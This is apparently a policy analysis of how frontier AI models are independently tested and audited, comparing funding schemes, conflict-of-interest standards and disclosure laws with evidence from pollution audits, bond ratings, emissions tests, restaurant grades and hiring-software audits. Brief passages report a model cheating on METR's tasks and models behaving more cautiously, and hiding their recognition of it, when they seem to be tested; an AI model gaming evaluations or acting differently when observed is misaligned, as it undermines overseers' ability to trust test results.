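On balance, the paid firm deserves more trust than the nonprofit if its fee is public and fixed in advance, and if no single developer provides much of its income. Without those conditions, it loses that advantage. Experiments in other industries suggest that letting clients choose and pay their auditors can seriously distort the results. The nonprofit is the better choice if it tests public models, which it can do without anyone's permission. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a weaker arrangement than either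 of these, because it was unpaid, depended on OpenAI for access and needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

### Pooled funding

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors, so that testers' income would not depend on the developers' goodwill. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spent $19 billion would pay $9.5 million, and one that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million, roughly what large American companies pay for financial audits.

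An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would set requirements for assessors and move each one to a different company after a fixed period. Rotation prevents assessors from becoming too close to one company, but it also loses the experience they gained there. METR's team spent eleven weeks learning how to interpret Anthropic's internal data, and a replacement team would have to learn the same things from the beginning.

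The plan would address who pays and who chooses the tester, but developers would still control access to their models. Koivula and Tlaie therefore also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. A fund that relies on voluntary contributions would struggle to impose those penalties, because the company could stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, convene the first members and provide the initial money, which would give the companies considerable influence at the start. Pooled funding would work better if a law made both the contributions and the access compulsory.

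Money is also a smaller problem now than when they wrote. They described philanthropic funding as unpredictable and insufficient, but donors' recent commitments to METR exceed what the highest-spending company in their example would pay in a year. Firms without such donors, and testers of less fashionable risks, still have a greater need for funding.

### Legal protection for testers

Some people test AI models without the developer's invitation, and the developer could close their accounts or sue them. A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a company's terms, that good-faith testers will not be penalised for their work. Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop wanted one, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Deb Raji, a researcher who has worked as an AI auditor, said that one barrier auditors face is a lack of protection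 against retaliation.

At the workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which works on the law of security research, explained that legal protections for software security testing don't clearly extend to tests for other harms, such as discrimination or toxic output. Someone who tricks a model into leaking data might therefore have more protection than someone who shows that it gives worse answers to one ethnic group. Geiger added that examples of researchers abandoning such work would help the case for reform, which suggests that advocates had few.

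A safe harbour would be most useful for public models, because testers could publish critical results without risking their accounts. It would not give anyone access to an unreleased model or automatically free METR from a non-disclosure agreement it had signed. A law would have to override the agreement to do that, as California's July 2025 text would have done for reports to the authorities.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

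The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need open-ended use of the model, enough time, and enough computing power for repeated and exploratory tests. They should also control the scope, methods and presentation of their results. The standard bars the developer from controlling the evaluator financially or organisationally, and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest.

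These conditions would exclude the worst arrangements, such as a two-day test with a report that the developer rewrites. Bak-Coleman criticizes the rules on conflicts of interest as much weaker than those in medicine and science. One question on the standard's checklist is whether any staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator can answer no even if a staff member left the developer last month or has a job offer from it. METR answered no for its assessment of Anthropic, although it disclosed the job talks separately. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

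The ban on control also covers only the company whose model is being tested, so a rival could control the evaluator without breaking it, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the rival held. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter when they write medical guidelines. An expert with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

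A few more questions about past jobs, job offers and competitors would close most of these gaps. Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to address. Nearly every tester of unreleased models hopes to test the next one, so asking about it would not help readers distinguish between testers. Only a legal right of access, or having a body other than the developer assign testers, would remove that pressure.

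A technical measure could help with the narrower problem of developers training models on test questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", so it can't train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. A similar arrangement for FrontierMath would have made a verbal promise unnecessary. But Google could still decide who took part in the pilot and which model they tested.

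### What a transparency report reveals about independence

The minimum disclosure California requires might reveal the testers' access to the model, which is one of the six parts of independence, but it doesn't have to reveal the other five. Anthropic's system cards disclose more when they include METR's notes on payment and editing, which are included because METR wants them there.

Legislators could require a developer to state most of these facts, since it knows what it paid, whom it chose, what access it gave and what its contract says about publication. But a developer usually doesn't know whether a tester's spouse owns shares in a rival, whether someone at the testing organization is negotiating for a job elsewhere, or what the organization's donors have invested in. Only the tester can find out and publish those facts, and California's law places no duty on testers.

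## What other industries show about paid auditors and disclosure duties

Too few organisations test frontier AI models for anyone to measure how a tester's findings depend on how it is chosen or paid. Researchers have measured this in industries with far more firms, sometimes by checking the auditor's figure against a second measurement. They have also studied what happened when governments made firms publish inspection or audit results.

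### Auditors chosen and paid by polluting plants

The most direct evidence comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were hired. Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's emissions, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

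The rules already included some safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

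The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, picked at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges that didn't compete for these audits made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

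Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked some plants that had stayed under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without attracting attention.

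Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as meeting the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more honestly at the plants assigned to it under the new system. The improvement therefore didn't depend on attracting more honest firms.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, but nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones, and the share of readings that met the limits barely changed. The dirtiest plants faced the greatest risk of severe penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time when it exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when it was less than 50% above the limit.

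Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have some weaker evidence that rechecking and rewarding accuracy mattered. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Under the old system, audit firms became more accurate after the colleges rechecked one of their plants. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing figures, and without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win business.

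Results from Gujarat's old system also suggest that rotating auditors does little on its own. The system limited how long an auditor could work for a plant, as the pooled-funding plan for AI testers would, but the plant chose the replacement.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors they were checking. The new system cost about $1,300 per plant, against a tentative estimate of $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution.

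### Separating payment from choice

A change in how bond rating agencies were paid gives clearer evidence on whether it matters who pays. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds for its ratings in 1970, while Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

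When only Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. This rise saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars.

This was not an experiment, and something else might have changed at S&P in 1974. But in the version published the following year, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) report that S&P raised its ratings only where it had more reason to please the issuer, because the expected fee was higher or the bond was riskier. This makes payment the most likely explanation. The comparison shows that S&P became more generous, but its new ratings were not necessarily wrong, because the old ones might have been too harsh.

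Having investors pay for credit ratings doesn't remove the conflict of interest. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which participants' ratings leaned towards what their investor clients wanted, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. An AI tester paid by an insurer or a donor could have a similar incentive, perhaps to find more danger.

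Assessors who charge a fixed price still have a reason to please the customer. Private garages in New York State test whether cars meet emissions rules. Because prices are fixed, a garage can't attract drivers by charging less, but it can offer them an easier pass, and a loyal customer may bring valuable repair work. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 garages and other testing facilities.

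Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and each additional competitor, up to the sixth, made them more lenient. Competition increased leniency most at new facilities, which had few regular customers, and less at facilities whose customers were unlikely to leave.

Bennett and colleagues inferred leniency from pass rates without retesting the cars, and facilities do not choose their locations at random. But differences between the cars are very unlikely to explain the results, and competition had a larger effect where the test was easier to manipulate. A mechanic could test a cleaner car in place of an older one, while newer cars have a computer that records faults, which makes cheating harder.

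The driver's freedom to go elsewhere seems to have caused the problem here. Illinois's ban on audit fees that depend on the result would not remove the pressure this freedom creates.

### Grades in restaurant windows

The best-known successful disclosure rule is Los Angeles County's requirement that restaurants post hygiene grades, although part of the evidence for its success is now disputed. Inspectors had long scored restaurants, but customers rarely saw the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. Two months later the county began issuing each restaurant a card to display in its window, with an A for a score of at least 90, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79.

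Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used inspection and tax records for 13,544 restaurants. They estimate that requiring restaurants to display their grades raised the average inspection score by 4.4 points out of 100, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. Some cities took months to make display compulsory, and scores there rose by 3.25 points while it was still voluntary. This might mean that restaurants will disclose good grades voluntarily, but they may also have been preparing for a compulsory rule.

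Before grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's hygiene score had no measurable effect on its revenue. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. The grade was easy to understand, came from an inspector the restaurant had not chosen, and was visible to customers while they could still go elsewhere.

Scores might have risen because inspectors became more generous once a low grade could hurt a business, not because kitchens were cleaner. Jin and Leslie answered this objection with hospital records, which showed that admissions for foodborne illness fell 20%.

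*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the fall in admissions did not hold up with better data and methods. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards appeared, so illness would have dropped anyway. In a summary of the same work, Ho and colleagues report the same apparent effect in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading.

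Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result in a reply, writing that hospital admissions fell in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California. But the difference was not statistically significant when they compared Los Angeles only with the rest of Southern California. This is a serious weakness, because the Southern California counties are the ones that had the same outbreak. However, Ho and colleagues' improved methods could have missed a substantial benefit, so their work doesn't prove that the cards failed to prevent illness.

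The evidence that customers responded to the grades is therefore much stronger than the evidence that fewer people became ill. Inspectors may also have graded generously. *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption* (2020), a study of the same inspections, warns that seemingly minor details of a disclosure rule can encourage regulatory capture, in which officials serve the businesses they regulate.

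### Bias audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required a yearly independent audit of any software that employers rely on heavily to choose whom to hire or promote. Employers must also post the results on their websites and tell candidates about the software.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can comply by publishing even a very low ratio.

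Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers in late 2023, as job applicants might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. The law was only a few months old at the time, and the sample may not represent the whole city because it came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates.

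The low numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because each employer largely decides whether its software is covered. If two employers use the same program, the law may apply only to the one that gives the program's score more weight than any other factor. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. When a report is missing, an outsider can't tell whether the employer broke the law or had no duty to publish, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

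The published results looked reassuring, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many of the hiring tools on the market, and possibly most, fall below that level. Several audit providers said some of their clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. One employer in New York took its report down, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

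Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers hid bad results, but employers had a reason to. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day for failing to publish, but a published bad ratio could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs much more. Readers therefore can't assume the published results are typical, as in the earlier example of a developer that shows only its clean tests.

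A later state review found that the city had also missed potential problems in the audits that employers did publish. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency responsible found one problem in 32 published audits, while the New York State Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls never reached the right agency.

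The agency could have used its workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, but it did neither. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The hiring law lacked the features that helped in Gujarat and Los Angeles. Employers chose their own auditors, nobody routinely repeated the auditors' calculations, and job applicants could do little with the results. A diner who sees a C grade can eat elsewhere, but an applicant who finds a worrying ratio can withdraw or ask for another form of assessment, which the employer usually doesn't have to provide.

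### What carries over to AI

These industries differ from frontier AI most in how easily someone can check an assessor's work.

| Setting | What the assessor judges | Pass mark | How someone else could check | Size of the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's plants | Pollution | Legal limit | Measure the same outlet again | 473 plants in the experiment; 42 audit firms in its first year |
| Bond ratings | Risk of default | None, only a scale | Compare ratings with later defaults | Two agencies in the study |
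| New York's cars | Exhaust, or faults the car's computer has recorded | State standard | Test the car again | 11,423 testing facilities |
| Los Angeles restaurants | Hygiene violations | Points for each grade | Send another inspector | More than 20,000 restaurants |
| New York City's hiring software | Selection rates by race and sex | None; 0.8 is a rule of thumb | Recalculate from the same data | Unknown |
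| Frontier AI | Compliance, abilities or catastrophic risk | The developer's own rules for compliance; no agreed limit for risk | Re-examine records or rerun some tests | A handful of developers and few testers |

Gujarat's rechecks would transfer well to compliance audits. A second auditor could check whether a developer ran a promised test, or whether a committee met before a release, and should get the same answer as the first. The second auditor could also rerun some benchmarks.

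Judgements about risk are much harder to recheck. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. A very different figure from a second tester would not show that either tester was dishonest. There would also be no true value to measure accuracy against, so a bonus for accuracy might encourage testers to guess what the checkers would say.

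False reports would also be harder to detect among so few companies. In Gujarat, they showed up as a cluster of hundreds of readings just below the limit. Anthropic's research acceleration also came out just below a threshold on one indicator, but a single figure isn't enough to show a pattern. Honest measurements sometimes fall just below a limit too, as 19% of the colleges' particle readings did.

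If there were six developers, rechecking 20% of audits would mean rechecking about one a year. Rechecking a random selection of findings within every audit would make more sense. An outside body could still assign auditors, even from a short list. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn how a client works, and these longer assignments would suit AI companies.

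The emissions study casts some doubt on the hope that more demand for AI audits will produce a better market. California's legislators expected a legal duty to help the auditing profession grow, but if developers choose their auditors, new firms may compete by being lenient. Keeping the market small would not solve the problem either, because losing a client would hurt an AI auditor more than losing a driver would hurt a garage. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but that in the United States this has not been enough to keep reports reliable.

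Honest audits might also affect AI companies less than they affected Gujarat's dirtiest plants. Those plants risked closure or losing their electricity, whereas a frontier developer in Illinois risks only a modest fine. The emergency powers in the proposed FRONTIER Act would be closer to the penalties the plants faced.

A simple public grade for AI models could influence the businesses that buy them, as the cards influenced diners. But the victims of a catastrophe may not be among those buyers. There is also no agreed standard for an A, so a developer could improve its grade and sales without making a catastrophe less likely.

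New York City's problem with unclear coverage should be smaller for frontier AI, because the laws use computing power and revenue to define who is covered, and the public already knows most of the companies. The fear of lawsuits carries over more directly. A critical audit could help a plaintiff in a case like California's against OpenAI, so a developer might prefer paying a small fine to publishing it. Illinois can at least notice a missing report, since developers must send the state a copy. But finding faults in the reports will require staff who check them as carefully as the Comptroller's staff did.

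## Whether disclosure can take the place of audits

New York City's hiring law shows that a government can require audits and still learn little from them. California's legislators removed audits from SB 53 and kept only a duty to publish. The argument for requiring only publication is that qualified auditors are scarce and lack settled standards, while published reports provide evidence at low cost and leave testing methods free to change. On this view, penalties for false statements keep companies honest, and an audit can give people more confidence than it justifies.

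Someone could accept all of that and still want audits in a few years. Disclosure can replace audits permanently only if it also results in someone outside the company checking whether the company's account is true, which is the main purpose of an audit.

### Where institutes, companies and officials stand

Two policy institutes that favour disclosure laws treat them as a beginning. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls California's SB 53 a critical first step that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". The report says the state will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

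The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned before SB 53. Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the work. In a passage that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) quotes, they wrote that "Transparency alone is insufficient", because tobacco companies had distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. They concluded that industry's claims needed independent verification. The report that informed SB 53 therefore gives little support to the idea that disclosure is enough, although the Act does not require such verification.

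ARI argues that SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments but sets no minimum for what those commitments must be. A large developer could write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant. The Act also does not require developers to reduce the catastrophic risks they find. ARI quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

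In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology is more cautious about audits. It expects outside assessment to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise, but warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend and that people disagree about which risks matter most. In earlier comments on a draft of the California report, the Center (2025) cited research arguing that rigorous independent evaluation requires information about a model's training and deployment. If so, disclosure is poorly suited to replace audits, because it is one of the things auditors need.

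Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the Illinois bill mandating third-party safety audits before it passed the legislature in May, according to Zimmermann's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026). In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026).

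Both companies have something to gain. They already work with outside testers, so a legal duty would cost them less than it would cost a rival that doesn't. The federal bill would also replace state audit rules with a single national scheme. The companies' position is therefore weaker evidence that the audits would be demanding, though these interests don't make it wrong.

Opponents mostly object to state mandates or to their timing. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) argues that conflicting state laws would confuse developers, and notes that lawmakers in 45 states had introduced 1,561 AI-related bills by March 2026. It quotes Daniel Didech, lead sponsor of SB 315 in the Illinois House, as agreeing that "The states shouldn't be doing this" and that a federal approach would be best. The Center's corporate advisory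 council includes Meta and Amazon, though that doesn't show that either company approved the article. Meta later signed the White House accord, agreeing to hire an external auditor. A company can consistently oppose mandatory audits and agree to voluntary ones, since it keeps control of the terms under the accord.

Some of the Carnegie report's contributors also have ties to organisations that rules on disclosure or audits could affect. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, has joined OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' risk summaries. According to the report, all three finished their work on it before changing jobs. One of the report's writers works at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave. Transluce might benefit from more demand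 for outside assessment, so the contributors' interests don't all favour the same conclusion.

### Too few auditors

The Center for American Entrepreneurship points out that nobody licenses or certifies AI compliance auditors, and that no widely recognised standards govern their work. It predicts that audits will be inconsistent and even meaningless. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that formally opposed the Illinois bill according to Forkast, has made a similar argument. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, the group argues that there is no standard audit method, no credentialed auditors and no agreement about what counts as evidence.

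Supporters of oversight largely accept these facts, and the dispute is over what follows from them. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, says that "no healthy IVO market exists today". *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) describes AI assurance as an emerging field.

According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*, the delay until 2028 gives Illinois's developers, regulators and auditors enough time to prepare, and the law will encourage people to develop the missing expertise and standards. California's committee expected the same from its later start date in 2025. A firm deadline gives consultants a reason to hire and train people that a general hope of future work does not. But it doesn't ensure that they will be strict, and the study of New York's garages suggests that new entrants can compete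 by being lenient. The Illinois Act also doesn't appoint anyone to write the standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would provide accreditation and funding, which would address more of these problems than a start date can.

The size of the shortage depends on the kind of audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in an interview for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it doesn't understand. Few organisations outside the developers could assemble such a team. However, checking whether a committee met before a release takes much less expertise. The Stern Center likewise calls the SB 315 audit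 relatively modest because it concerns compliance with the company's own framework.

AnIntent cites a forecast that the Illinois audits will go to the four largest accounting firms and to members of the AI Evaluator Forum, such as METR and Transluce. The accounting firms have established audit methods and the evaluators have the technical ability. Neither group has both, but the Illinois Act lets them work together.

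METR's autumn investigation of Anthropic gives a rough idea of how many auditors would be needed. It took the equivalent of two and a half people about eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. Doing the same at six developers would occupy between three and four people for a year. METR examined only the pace of research, so a full compliance audit might take ten times as much work. Even that would occupy only about 35 people for a year, so audits wouldn't require a large profession, though it would be hard to find enough people with the right skills and no ties to the companies.

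The cost is also uncertain, because no developer has yet had an Illinois audit. If each specialist costs $500,000 a year including overheads, an investigation the size of METR's would cost about $300,000, and one ten times larger would cost $3 million. The larger sum is 0.6% of revenue for a company just meeting the $500 million threshold, and 0.015% for one earning $20 billion. These figures exclude the developer's staff time and secure facilities, which could add substantially to the cost. Even so, the likely fee is a poor reason for a large frontier developer to avoid an audit.

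Duplicated work could raise costs. The memo *AI Audits* proposes that developers also use the report they prepare under the European code, including its external evaluations and security reviews, to meet the requirements of several US bills. This would save some work, but a report about a model can't show whether the company kept its promises, so an auditor checking compliance would still need the company's records.

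A government could also avoid relying on a private market at the start by having federal examiners do all the work, as ARI's blueprint proposes. Some would test models, while a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks would inspect each company's safety practices. Once officials certified that there were enough accredited private assessors for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, each developer would have both a government examination and one by an assessor of its choice. Later, the government would replace most of its own examinations with those of a second private assessor, which it would choose.

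Two examiners would assess the same things, and any marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. This resembles the rechecks in Gujarat, and ARI borrows other protections as well. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no assessor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Only the government would judge whether a framework was adequate. The plan's weak point is staffing, since the government would be looking for the same scarce people. ARI therefore wants special hiring and pay powers.

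The shortage of auditors is therefore a reason to delay audits, narrow their scope or give government a larger role. It is a weaker reason to rely on disclosure permanently, because the organisations that might audit developers are often the ones that test their models. If good testers are scarce, transparency reports will have less outside testing to disclose.

### Cheap evidence and changing methods

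A better argument for disclosure is that nobody yet knows what the rules should be. The Carnegie report describes an evidence dilemma in which governments may lock in policies that don't work if they act too early, but leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. To address this, SB 53 lets companies, which have much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) had already recommended the Act as a model for transparency measures that generate evidence.

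If legislators in 2025 had required auditors to measure every model's time horizon, auditors would have had to do so for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, when METR could no longer get a robust figure with that method. A company writing its own report can change its method as soon as the old one fails.

Disclosure also adds little work for developers, since much of SB 53 turns existing practice into law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* predicts that transparency reports will become standard in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions. A buyer who insists on a report could then put pressure on a developer without help from the state.

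But a law produces evidence only if it makes companies publish some. A developer can satisfy the "extent" clause with a sentence that gives readers almost no information about how the testing went. The Carnegie report itself lists the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the choices that will determine how well California manages risk. Its case for SB 53 therefore depends partly on decisions the state has yet to make.

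Companies also have good reason to keep some evidence secret, and disclosure can't provide it. Brundage and colleagues give this as their main reason for wanting auditors to have access to non-public information. Anthropic's redactions from METR's November assessment, for example, left readers without most of the best evidence about the speed of Anthropic's research.

The fact that testing methods change is an argument only against audits that require a fixed technical test, which would soon be out of date. An Illinois auditor checks a company against a framework that the company can revise, so the methods can change as freely there as in California.

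Disclosure, like auditing, requires common standards if the aim is to compare companies. Two companies' biology scores can't be compared if they come from different tests, whether the scores appear in a system card or an auditor's report. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework includes both comparable transparency reports and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint lists these as obligations without stating their prerequisites, and that they have to come in sequence.

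### Whether penalties keep reports honest

If companies feared punishment for false statements, the state would not need to check every report. According to the Carnegie report, California's approach empowers government bodies to verify industry's claims. ARI replies that the Act provides no systematic way to do so, and that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Both descriptions can be true, because California officials can investigate a report they distrust, but nobody has to examine one that looks normal.

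A company's incentive to disclose depends heavily on the chance of detection. Suppose that omitting a damaging outside test from a report spares a developer a delay worth $50 million. If the state has a 5% chance of discovering the omission, the resulting fine and lost business would have to exceed $1 billion for disclosure to be cheaper. If an auditor raised the chance to 60%, about $83 million would be enough. In either case, nearly all of the deterrent has to come from lost business and reputation, because California's fine can't exceed $1 million per violation.

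Larger penalties would help, and Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* recommends serious criminal and civil ones alongside audits by certified organisations. But the state would still have to prove its case. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made at the time. A developer that never recorded how long its testers had access to a model could later give an honest-looking estimate that nobody could refute. Requiring developers to keep dated records of outside tests would cost little and would help both prosecutors and auditors.

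Supporters of disclosure can fairly answer that audits have a similar weakness. A company that lies to the public may also withhold files from its auditor, and the Illinois Act does not punish an auditor that signs a careless report. An employee who knows about the missing files is more likely to expose the lie than an outsider who doesn't. Incident reports can also reveal what a company left out. The federal bill would help because the U.S. House text counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, while California counts it only if someone is killed or injured.

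But whistleblowers and incidents expose problems only occasionally, and often after the harm is done. They also do little about statements that are true but uninformative, such as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2". METR noticed the problem because it compared the public report with the private one. An auditor could make the same comparison every year, before anyone had reason to complain.

### False comfort

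An audit can mislead people even when the auditor does everything right. Illinois's audit covers only compliance, but the headline of Zimmermann's article refers to "safety audits of AI models", and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says auditors will examine models' risks and the steps taken to reduce them. If a law firm's summary can give this impression, a customer who sees the word "audited" will probably assume that someone has judged the model safe.

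Another danger is that close contact with staff may make auditors lenient. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk would join the staff for Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who had become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, so an informative audit may require this contact.

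A system card that names a respected tester can give readers the same false comfort as an audit, with less work behind it. Anthropic's one-sentence summary of METR's work on Mythos 5.1 could have this effect. Illinois will at least require developers to publish the audit report, though with redactions.

One proposed answer is to examine the product instead of the company's promises. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes the verification that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have proposed as "an independent crash test of the products themselves". That would address the problem of a company that keeps its promises when those promises are weak. Unlike a car, however, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to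 be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI laboratory. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, while newer ones no longer did.

Both disclosure and audits can give false comfort. The problem is probably worse for audits, because a check required by law seems more official than a paragraph in a company's own document. Legislators could reduce it by requiring the auditor to state on the first page what it did not assess. Under ARI's blueprint, passing an examination would never give a developer immunity or a presumption in its favour in court, so a company could not use a narrow finding as a legal defence.

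### Fuller disclosure

Several options would go further than California's brief clause but cost less than a full audit. The simplest is to restore the July 2025 wording, which covered contracted testers' results, access, independence and restrictions.

This answers the objection that a vague duty yields little information. It also makes readers less likely to be falsely reassured by a named tester, because they would learn if the tester had only two days or could not publish freely. It needs no auditors and costs little, since the developer already knows nearly all of these facts.

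It would also help somewhat with enforcement. A tester can more easily contradict a company that claims six weeks of access when it gave two days than one that claims "rigorous" testing. This works only if the tester is free to speak, so legislators would have to restore the July text's protection for assessors who report concerns and extend it to those who report false descriptions of their work.

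Industry's record on disclosure weakens its case against audits. Chamber of Progress, whose partners, according to AnIntent, include Google, Apple and Amazon, objected to detailed transparency reports in California. A group can't convincingly argue that disclosure makes audits unnecessary while opposing the disclosure that would let readers judge an outside test.

A serious drawback of fuller disclosure is that developers who must publish bad results may commission fewer tests, and the July text would not have required any.

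### A duty to test or explain

Legislators could deal with that drawback by requiring an outside test for each major risk or a published explanation of why there was none. The European code already works roughly this way, although the explanations go mainly to officials.

This option answers the objection that testers are too scarce for a mandate, because a developer that looked for a tester and found none could still release its model. Governments and donors would also learn from the developer's explanation where the shortages were. If several companies reported that they could find no tester for chemical risks, anyone thinking of starting an organisation to do that testing would have evidence of demand.

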